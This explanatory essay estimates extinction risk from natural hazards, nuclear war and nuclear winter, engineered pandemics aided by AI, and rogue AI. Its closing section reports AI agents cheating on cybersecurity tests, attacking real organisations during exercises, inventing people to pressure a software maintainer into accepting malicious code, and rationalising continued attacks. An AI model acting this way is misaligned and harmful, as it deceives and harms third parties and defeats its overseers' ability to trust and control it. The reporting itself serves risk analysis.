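The calculation assumes that natural hazards are no more dangerous now than they were to early humans. Baum (2023), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that the distant past is a poor guide to the present risk of a natural global catastrophe, because modern society may be more fragile. Hunter-gatherers did not depend on power grids or on grain from another continent. The last supereruption, at Taupo in New Zealand, was about 25,400 years ago, and farming is only about 10,000 years old, so no farming society has ever lived through one.

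Applied to those 10,000 years, the formula allows a much higher risk that a natural disaster will end civilisation:

2.3 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 1 in 4,300 a year, or about 2% a century

Baum's objection is stronger for collapse than for extinction. People today are far more numerous and widespread than their ancestors, which should make it harder for any natural disaster to kill everyone.

Some hazards are partly natural. Air travel, for example, could carry a new disease to places it once could not have reached. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a natural disease could have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone only if modern conditions had made the risk from natural disease at least 14 times higher, or at least 870 times higher using the strictest limit. Most of the danger would then come from those conditions.

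For new technologies, the 200,000 years are no help, because nobody faced nuclear weapons or advanced AI for nearly all of that time. For the 80 years of the nuclear age, the same formula gives:

2.3 ÷ 80 ≈ 3% a year

Humanity's survival since 1945 is strong evidence only against yearly extinction risks above about 3%. A yearly risk that high would compound to a more than 90% chance of extinction over a century.

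Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They mention that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If a nuclear war had a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone, even the lower of Kennedy's odds would imply an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risks. This comparison depends on the one in a thousand figure, which is an assumption.

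## Would anyone survive a nuclear war?

Whether a nuclear war has even a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone depends mostly on what happens after the explosions. In CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), an announcement for a Stanford University lecture, the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon says that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people and that fallout would kill about a tenth as many. He says climate damage and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions, which approaches the world's population.

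Blast and radiation would leave most of humanity alive, so extinction would have to come mainly through nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities would have to block enough sunlight to make harvests fail, and the survivors would have to find no other way to feed themselves.

### From warheads to soot

The number of warheads in the world is fairly well known, but nobody knows how many a war would involve or where they would land. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study the US Congress requested, proposes four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It says a country would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. Targets matter as much as numbers, because a missile silo in open country has far less around it to burn than a city centre.

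The amount of soot is a product of four quantities:

soot = number of fires × area of each × fuel burned per square metre × share of fuel that becomes soot

Suppose 100 fires each burn 13 square kilometres, about the area that burned at Hiroshima, and 2% of the fuel becomes soot. With 160 kg of fuel per square metre, the result is:

100 × 13 million × 160 kg × 0.02 ≈ 4.2 million tonnes

With 10 kg of fuel per square metre, the fires would produce only 0.26 million tonnes of soot. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) simulated fires with this amount of fuel and with a higher amount. At the lower amount, the soot soon dropped out of the lower atmosphere and had no effect on the global climate. At the higher amount, 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past sent soot into the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect on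 sunlight lasted about four years, whereas earlier studies had found 8 to 15.

Real cities are hard to place on this scale. According to the National Academies, researchers know much less about the fuel in cities than in forests. Modern building materials differ from those in the cities that burned in the Second World War. A blast wave can put out flames or start new fires, and little is known about how rubble burns. The National Academies consider fires and their emissions one of the two most uncertain parts of the chain, along with how people would respond.

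### Would the soot rise high enough?

Soot, like volcanic sulphur, lasts for years only if it gets above the rain. It absorbs much more sunlight than sulphuric acid droplets do, and this heats the surrounding air and lifts the soot further. Smoke from large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose in this way and lasted for months. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but those fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the 5 million tonnes that researchers commonly assume for a small nuclear war.

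The main dispute is about that 5 million tonnes. It comes from a scenario in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton warheads, roughly the size of the Hiroshima bomb. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated the fires instead of assuming how high the soot would go. They found that the fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 km, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

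When Reisner and colleagues put 5 million tonnes of soot between 9 and 13 km up in their model, it produced about as much cooling as earlier studies had found. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) therefore attributes the disagreement with those studies to the source of the soot and the type of fire.

Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and his colleagues objected that the simulated fires had too little fuel and too much wind, and that the 40-minute simulations were too short. They also said that Reisner's team had left out the heat released when water condenses in a smoke column, which helps the smoke rise.

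In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner and colleagues added simulations with a range of fuel loads. They argued that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere would come early in the fire, but agreed that condensation needed more research. They pointed out that their wind of 2.4 metres per second was gentle enough for a firestorm, a fire so intense that it draws in air from all sides and drives a tall column of smoke upwards. They conceded that their simulation had not produced one, but thought firestorms unlikely in dense Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

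That concession limits the 2018 result. It is good evidence that an ordinary urban fire would leave most of its soot too low in the atmosphere to cool the climate much, but the cooling that Robock's group predicts comes from firestorms. The argument about concrete also concerns South Asian cities and small warheads, so it is weak evidence about a war between the United States and Russia.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the American weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. He suspects that the laboratories' interests explain part of this, because a severe nuclear winter would starve a country that struck first even if nobody struck back. He may be right, but the laboratories' interests are not evidence about how much fuel a city contains or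 how high the smoke would rise.

Recent modelling covers some of the range between a small nuclear war and an all-out one. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, by Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, used a Canadian climate model to simulate the release of 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot over the United States and Russia. More than two thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 km and was gone within a year. Six to fifteen years after the war, the world was on average 0.17°C cooler with 12 million tonnes of soot and 0.62°C cooler with 24 million. Doubling the soot more than tripled the lasting cooling because a thicker cloud lifted more of its soot too high for rain to remove.

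In the smaller case, the first northern summer was unexpectedly 0.36°C warmer than normal, partly because the heated air above sent more heat down to the surface. No earlier study had reported this warming, and other models have not yet confirmed it. The Canadian model became unstable with more than about 40 million tonnes of soot, so it cannot simulate the 150 million tonnes that most studies assume for a full-scale war. A 1990 estimate for such a war ranged from 20 to 290 million tonnes.

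Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues simulated a front-line nuclear conflict near the Ukraine-Russia border in *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (2026). Ranjithkumar told the University of Exeter that even a small regional war could disrupt the climate worldwide for years.

The National Academies did no modelling of their own and did not say which camp was right. They recommended that several research groups run their models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists already do for global warming. A United Nations panel is due to publish its assessment in 2027.

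### From cooling to famine

Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues published the best-known estimates of the resulting famine in 2022. They assumed six different amounts of soot in the stratosphere, then used models of the climate, four major crops and ocean fisheries to work out how much food each country would have.

| Soot, million tonnes | Warheads on cities | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
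|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows cover wars between India and Pakistan, and the last covers a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, with attacks on China as well. The widely quoted totals of more than 2 billion and more than 5 billion deaths come from these scenarios.

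Both totals are for very large wars. India and Pakistan together have fewer than 500 warheads, so they could not currently fight the war in the fifth row. In the last row, 4,400 warheads all hit cities. That is more than twice as many warheads as in the National Academies' largest scenario. If a real war put less soot into the stratosphere, fewer people would starve.

With 5 million tonnes of soot, simulated crops yielded 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, the loss was about 90% in the third and fourth years. Farming regions cooled by up to 14.8°C; in the last ice age, the world as a whole was about 5°C colder than now. Fish stocks fell less than crops, but wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

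The physics of cooling is better understood than the earlier links, but the effects on crops are harder to model than usual. Researchers built most crop models to study gradual warming, and the National Academies found few that could represent sudden cold.

The number of deaths also depends heavily on what people do. The table is based on a scenario in which all international food trade stops, stored food runs out in the first year, and people eat half of the grain that would have gone to livestock. Each country then gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, and the rest get nothing.

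Xia and colleagues also estimated that there would be enough food for everyone, even with 47 million tonnes of soot, if people ate all the crops now grown for animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food evenly across the world. Deaths from starvation in the same war could therefore range from none, in principle, to 2.5 billion. Both perfect sharing and a complete, lasting halt to trade are very unlikely after a nuclear war.

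If a war put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, sharing food could not save most people. The world would have about 77% fewer calories even if people ate half of the grain now fed to animals.

Other omissions bias the estimates in both directions. The calculations leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, sudden frosts that kill crops, and damage from fallout and ultraviolet light. They also leave out hardier crops, greenhouses, and foods such as seaweed and mushrooms that could partly replace the lost harvests. And they count people killed in the war among those who need food.

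### Could the famine kill everyone?

The estimates used food and population data for 2010, when the countries in the study had 6.7 billion people. Even if the direct deaths and the famine deaths did not overlap at all, the worst case would leave:

6.7 billion − 0.36 billion − 5.34 billion = 1 billion people

To bring the population below the forecasters' threshold of 5,000, something would then have to kill 99.9995% of these survivors.

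Many survivors would live in the Southern Hemisphere or the tropics. In the 150-million-tonne case, food supplies fall by about 99% in the United States, Russia and China, but by only 65% in India. Australia does best because wheat provides almost half of its calories once trade stops, and the simulated wheat there grows about as well as before or better. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries.

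The result for Australia relies on one crop in one model, which uses spring wheat to represent every kind of wheat. Large numbers of refugees would probably arrive from Asia, and an enemy might attack Australia too. But even if Australia failed, people in other places would still have some food, and humanity would go extinct only if all of those places failed too.

Survivors would lack more than food. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could cause water and power systems to collapse and overwhelm governments when people needed them most. Farms would be short of fuel, fertiliser and spare parts, and hospitals short of medicine. Disease and fighting over food could kill a large share of the billion people who might otherwise live.

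These are good reasons to think the toll could exceed Xia's estimate, but weaker reasons to expect extinction, because people farmed and fished for thousands of years without electricity or imported fertiliser. A smaller population would also need less food, and the soot would gradually fall out of the sky. The cold would last more than a decade but would be worst in the first few years.

Ultraviolet light could also kill people, because hot soot in the stratosphere damages the ozone layer. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, estimate that a war producing 5 million tonnes of soot could cause up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over a century. With 150 million tonnes, the soot would at first block so much sunlight that skin cancer deaths over the century would fall by up to 17,000. Famine would kill far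 more people. Ultraviolet damage to crops could matter more than skin cancer, but nobody has measured it. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, found that a small war in the tropics would destroy more ozone than a large one further north.

Most researchers therefore expect many people to survive even the worst case. Oman's highest estimate of the chance that a very severe nuclear winter would kill everyone was 1 in 10,000. Toon is more pessimistic and compares nuclear winter with the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which wiped out about 75% of known species, though he notes that the impact was a more extreme shock. People can also store grain, build greenhouses and plan for the next harvest, which no animal that survived the impact could do.

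### How likely is such a war?

The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace institute's yearbook. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and most of the rest were retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. Nuclear-armed countries had placed 4,012 on missiles or at bases with aircraft, and kept 2,100 to 2,200 of those on high alert. Russia and the United States owned about 83% of the usable warheads.

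The total has fallen since 1986 because both countries have been dismantling old warheads faster than they add new ones. SIPRI expects this to reverse soon. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the number of usable warheads had already grown by roughly 130 in a year. China has about 620 warheads and is adding them faster than any other country. In March 2026, President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal.

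Arms control has weakened at the same time. New START, which had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026, and as of June they had not agreed on a successor. Without it, both countries can build bigger arsenals, and each knows less about the other's. In May, a conference to review the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons ended without an agreed text for the third time in a row.

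Past crises show how a war could begin by mistake. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine wrongly believed that war had broken out and considered firing a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, another officer on board, persuaded him not to. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false.

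Time also mattered in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, as writing that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". In May 2025, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, but both governments took steps to avoid escalation. Such episodes are evidence that dangerous situations keep arising and that people have so far stopped them in time, but they don't provide a reliable failure rate.

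In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. The median expert put the chance of nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people before 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. A sample of the American public gave 10%.

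Respondents considered a war between Russia and NATO the most likely cause of a nuclear catastrophe, but they divided the risk fairly evenly among five rivalries, including those between China and the United States and between India and Pakistan. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. Experts thought six proposed policies could together halve it. The most popular was a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, but experts gave it only a 15% chance of being set up.

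The survey is limited because few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and they answered before New START expired. There is also weak evidence that earlier experts were too pessimistic. A 2005 survey of 79 security specialists gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, but that estimate already implied an 80% chance of no attack.

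If the risk stayed constant, 5% in about 20 years would compound to roughly 23% over a century, and 1% would compound to about 5%. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for existential catastrophe through nuclear war would then imply that:

- on the experts' figure, about one such war in 230 would cause an existential catastrophe (0.1% ÷ 23%)
- on the superforecasters' figure, about one in 50 would (0.1% ÷ 5%)

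Many wars that killed 10 million people would be far too small to threaten everyone, so the implied share for an all-out war is even higher. If a billion people would survive Xia's worst case, shares this large are hard to justify by extinction alone. They are easier to defend if civilisation might never recover, or if future arsenals grow much larger than today's.

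## Could an engineered virus reach everyone?

Survivors can carry a disease from place to place, whereas hunger after a nuclear winter would not spread to the scattered places that still had food. To end humanity, though, a disease would have to reach almost everyone.

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. A disease that killed 99.9% of them would leave about 8 million, roughly the population of New York City. To leave fewer than 5,000 people, the forecasters' threshold for extinction, it would have to kill about 99.99994%, or all but one person in every 1.6 million.

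The share of people a virus kills is the share it infects multiplied by the share of those infected who die, so both would have to be almost 100% to cause extinction. A virus that killed everyone it infected but reached 95% of people would leave 410 million alive. One that infected everyone and killed 99% would leave 82 million.

### Why natural disease is unlikely to end humanity

To reach everyone, a virus would have to arrive on remote islands and in other places with few visitors before the people there cut themselves off. Remoteness offers only limited protection. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, note that the 1918 influenza reached virtually every human community and that chickenpox can infect more than 95% of a population. However, people don't go into hiding to avoid chickenpox, so that figure may overstate how far a virus would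 spread if they did.

People also differ in their genes and past infections, so a few usually survive a disease that kills most of their neighbours. Rabies is a near exception, since it kills nearly everyone who goes untreated, but it hardly ever passes from person to person.

People also start to avoid each other as deaths mount, and they have more reason to do so the deadlier the disease looks. If each infected person would normally infect four others, but frightened people cut their contacts by 80%, each case leads to only 0.8 new ones and the outbreak shrinks.

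The worst recorded population collapses happened when European diseases, often several at once, reached Native American peoples with no immunity to them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite losses of 86% among the Massachusett and 98% among the Western Abenaki. If 98% of people died today, 164 million would remain. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, but he knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

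Natural outbreaks are much more likely than biological weapons to kill a million people. The forecasting group Samotsvety counts four pandemics of that size in the last hundred years, which would imply a 34% chance of another within ten years. Its members lowered this to 22%, and put the chance for biological weapons at 2.2%. But respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey thought an engineered pandemic was more likely than a natural one to cause human extinction.

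### What deliberate design could change

No existing disease combines extreme lethality, easy transmission, worldwide reach and resistance to treatment, though each of these traits exists separately. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think that evolution is unlikely to combine them, but that someone might be able to do so with biotechnology.

*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), a Geneva Centre for Security Policy report by Anjali Gopal and three colleagues, describes two ways a pandemic could bring down society. In one, a "wildfire" pandemic, a very contagious and lethal disease kills or frightens away so many of the people who deliver food, water, power and law enforcement that those services fail. This also endangers people who avoided the disease.

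A "stealth" pandemic spreads with few symptoms and causes severe harm years later, as HIV does. Most of humanity could be infected before anyone saw a reason to keep away from other people, so changes in behaviour would offer no protection. Isolation would also protect people less, because an apparently healthy traveller can carry the disease anywhere.

Gopal and her colleagues believe that rapid vaccines and ordinary face masks would fail against both wildfire and stealth pandemics. Against a wildfire pandemic, they want much better protective equipment, given first to essential workers while everyone else stays at home. Against a stealth pandemic, they want laboratories to sequence all the genetic material in routine samples to detect an unfamiliar virus before people fall ill. Better ventilation and germ-killing lights would reduce indoor infection in either case.

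Both scenarios end in the collapse of society, which is far from reducing humanity to 5,000 survivors. In a wildfire pandemic, the fear that closes power stations would also keep people apart. A stealth pandemic comes closer to infecting everyone, but it would still have to kill nearly all of them, and early detection would give doctors years to look for a treatment. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks extinction would be most plausible if one or more pathogens combined with some other disaster. Mirror bacteria could avoid some of these limits by infecting people from soil and water, but they do not yet exist.

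### Three ways to estimate the risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate the risk of extinction from biological weapons. One was to take the 2008 survey's median estimate of 2% for engineered pandemics.

Another started from research that deliberately makes pathogens more dangerous. A report for the US government had put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in such work in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe:

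(0.002% to 0.1%) × 2 × 4 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1 in 60 million to 1 in 1.25 million a year

The remaining method extrapolates from past violence. In the record of terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons, attacks that kill ten times as many people are about three times rarer. If this pattern continued all the way up, the share of attacks that killed more than 5 billion people would be:

(5 billion)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

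With one attack a year and a 10% chance that such a disaster causes human extinction, the yearly risk is 0.0000014, or about 1 in 700,000. Besiroglu's example for biological attack gave a figure ten times lower because it used 0.0000014 as the chance of the attack itself, but the higher figure follows from the formula. A similar calculation for wars gives about 1 in 2 million a year.

| Method | Extinction risk per century |
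|---|---|
| 2008 survey (to 2100) | 1 in 50 |
| Extrapolation from terrorist attacks | 1 in 7,000 |
| Extrapolation from wars | 1 in 20,000 |
| Risky research, high estimate | 1 in 12,500 |
| Risky research, low estimate | 1 in 625,000 |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is higher still, although it also includes outcomes short of extinction.

Every method depends on a guess. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary". The extrapolation from terrorism also goes far beyond its evidence. A review of 42 bioterrorism incidents found only one with any deaths, the American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The two calculations from historical data do not account for technology that makes powerful weapons much easier to build, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider the main source of future risk. They warn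 that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

### Who would want to kill everyone?

Eleven states ran offensive biological weapons programmes at some point between 1915 and 2000, according to the histories Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite. Those histories record 18 known or possible uses. One Japanese attack in China started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

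States have had the most money and the best scientists, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to build a weapon that could end humanity. Like Ord, they worry that a government might build one as a deterrent, particularly if the biological weapons treaty broke down. In 2017 that treaty had a support staff of three and an annual budget of less than $1 million, while the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban had more than 450 permanent posts and about $77 million.

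A few small groups have wanted most or all of humanity dead. The best known is Aum Shinrikyo, but sources disagree about its aims. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that it sought biological weapons expressly to cause extinction, whereas ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that it meant to spare its own members, who numbered several thousand. If it had succeeded in that, the number of survivors would have been close to the forecasters' threshold. Thorstad denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity.

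EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* says the cult Aum Shinrikyo had a budget of $1 billion and scientists with doctorates, yet could not carry out a successful anthrax attack. Its deadly attacks used nerve gas. Neither anthrax nor nerve gas spreads from person to person, so even a competent attack with either would have been local.

Aum's history is good evidence that money and degrees were not enough in the 1990s. It is weaker evidence about a group with modern tools, and AI might provide some of the skill the cult lacked.

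### How much could AI add?

AI systems now answer difficult biology questions better than most specialists. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI did better on computer-based biology tasks than beginners with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts.

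For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table gives the experts' median answers.

| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
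| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI and on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that o3 had done so by April 2025. This suggests that the experts underestimated how fast AI was improving. It does not automatically raise the risk to 1.5%, because an expert who learned how early AI had passed might decide that the test was a poor measure of danger.

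GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result for attackers working alone. If AI increased the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI equates this with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average toll per epidemic of:

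12,000 ÷ (1.0% − 0.15%) ≈ 1.4 million deaths

That would be a terrible disaster, but it is less than 0.02% of humanity. Neither study estimates the chance of extinction. The pattern that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for terrorism gives a rough idea, because it makes an attack that kills 5 billion people rarer than one that kills 100,000 by a factor of:

(5 billion ÷ 100,000)^0.5 ≈ 224

Assuming the same 10% chance of extinction after such an attack, the experts' estimate of 0.3% a year implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 7,500 per century, and 1.5% implies about 1 in 1,500. Even the higher risk is a fiftieth of Ord's figure.

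This calculation assumes that AI makes attacks more frequent without making the worst ones deadlier. That is reasonable if AI only helps more people do what experts can already do, but not if it also helps experts design pathogens that nobody could have designed before. GovAI expects much greater damage in scenarios where AI helps discover new viruses. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that a Stanford team has already used AI to design a synthetic virus unlike any seen in nature. This result makes it harder to assume that no engineered virus could be deadlier than existing diseases, although a new virus is not necessarily dangerous.

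Forecasters have not generally shared Ord's view that engineered pandemics are a greater threat than nuclear war. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought biological risks were less likely than either AI or nuclear war to cause human extinction. They made these forecasts before the recent advances in AI.

### Is hands-on skill still an obstacle?

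Sceptics argue that nobody can learn laboratory work from a chatbot. Experiments depend on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice, and Aum's failures suggest that it matters.

The best test so far took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). One group could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that together modelled the making of a virus.

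In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group. The AI models' safety filters were off, so refusals do not explain the result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Pooling the results for all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range ran from a 26% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase, so a very large benefit from those models is unlikely, but a useful one is still possible.

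Bad advice from the AI models contributed to the beginners' failure, along with their lack of practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed the beginners' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They report that the models often gave wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most serious mistakes. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect. The original result is poor evidence about current AI, but it is still good evidence that high test scores do not guarantee success in a laboratory.

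Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard because some misuse would need only basic laboratory skills. Their argument is strong for smaller attacks but weaker for extinction, since a pathogen that could reach and kill nearly everyone would presumably be much harder to make than the simplest weapon.

Automation could also reduce the need for skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells, and do not show that a beginner could use such a laboratory for dangerous work.

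Developers' own tests often leave this question open. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which beginners wrote hypothetical plans with either the company's model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. The plans written with Beam scored lower. The trial included no laboratory work, so it could not measure whether any plan would succeed. It also compared Beam only with another AI model, so it does not show how much either one adds to an ordinary internet search.

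### What the safeguards can stop

AI companies now restrict some biology questions. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and Bettelheim and Owens report that its latest models limit access to research that people could misuse. Anthropic also looks for suspicious activity among its users, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases could have supported biological weapons development, including two that involved research to enhance dangerous viruses.

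Anthropic concluded that researchers linked to hostile states regularly get around its controls, and that companies will need to verify who their users are. It does not present these cases as evidence that an AI-assisted attack is imminent. The same research can serve medicine or weapons, and it is hard to tell which a user intends.

The experts' drop from 1.25% to 0.4% assumes that the most capable models stay under their developers' control, with protection against users who try to trick them, and that the law requires DNA suppliers to check both customers and orders. A company cannot enforce its rules on a copy of a model that someone has downloaded and altered, but the check on DNA orders would still apply. This is a good reason not to rely on AI companies alone. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, similarly wants several layers of defence in place before anyone proves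 that AI can produce effective biological weapons.

These measures should work best against an isolated beginner, who depends on commercial AI and has to buy DNA. They offer less protection against a state with its own laboratories and experts.

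## Could a rogue AI kill everyone?

Checks on AI users and DNA orders guard against people who want to cause harm. With rogue AI, nobody has to want that. The argument that this could end in extinction has five steps:

1. AI systems surpass people at planning and science.
2. Their goals differ from what their makers intended.
3. They gain the means to act in the world.
4. People cannot stop them.
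5. Everyone dies, because the system aims at that or as a side effect of something else it does.

If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% per step it is about 3%, and at 10% it is 1 in 100,000. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore give very different probabilities of extinction.

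### Surpassing people at planning and science

In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, found that the length of the cybersecurity tasks leading models could finish alone was doubling every few months. The doubling had sped up over time, and recent models had beaten even the earlier trend. With a doubling time of four months, for example, a limit of one hour's work would become eight hours within a year. These results are contrary to what Brookings, an American think tank, argued in July 2025, which was that language models were no longer improving as rapidly as they had in 2022 and 2023.

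AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). This may be the start of a cycle in which each generation of systems helps to make a better one.

Doubts about this step now concern the kind of task more than the pace of progress. A hacking exercise has a clear goal and quick feedback, but a plan to take over the world would have neither, and nobody could rehearse it. Rendall and colleagues describe current measurements of AI ability as imprecise and often off target. They also report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. These are good reasons to expect a slower and more uneven transition, but they don't show that AI will stop short of human ability, and a system doesn't have to beat people at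 everything to be hard to control.

### Goals that nobody intended

*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes several ways an AI's goals can go wrong. In specification gaming, a system follows the wording of its instructions but defeats their purpose. In a treacherous turn, it behaves well during training but pursues different priorities after deployment.

Specification gaming is common. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model in one analysis sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than less capable ones, and AISI concluded that training methods strongly shape this behaviour. That is mildly encouraging, because developers can change how they train a model.

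A more serious case followed later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which AI agents, systems that work through long tasks on their own, tried to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had given them access to the real internet and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were runs of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, about one in five of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI found no resulting harm.

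*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulated repeats to test whether the model had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. In its written reasoning, the model often described its targets as simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

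Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during exercises that a setup error had connected to the internet. Anthropic first said that the models seemed to think they were in a simulation, but later concluded that their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. In the most worrying case, the model hardly changed its behaviour when it saw stronger hints that the targets were real, although it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous.

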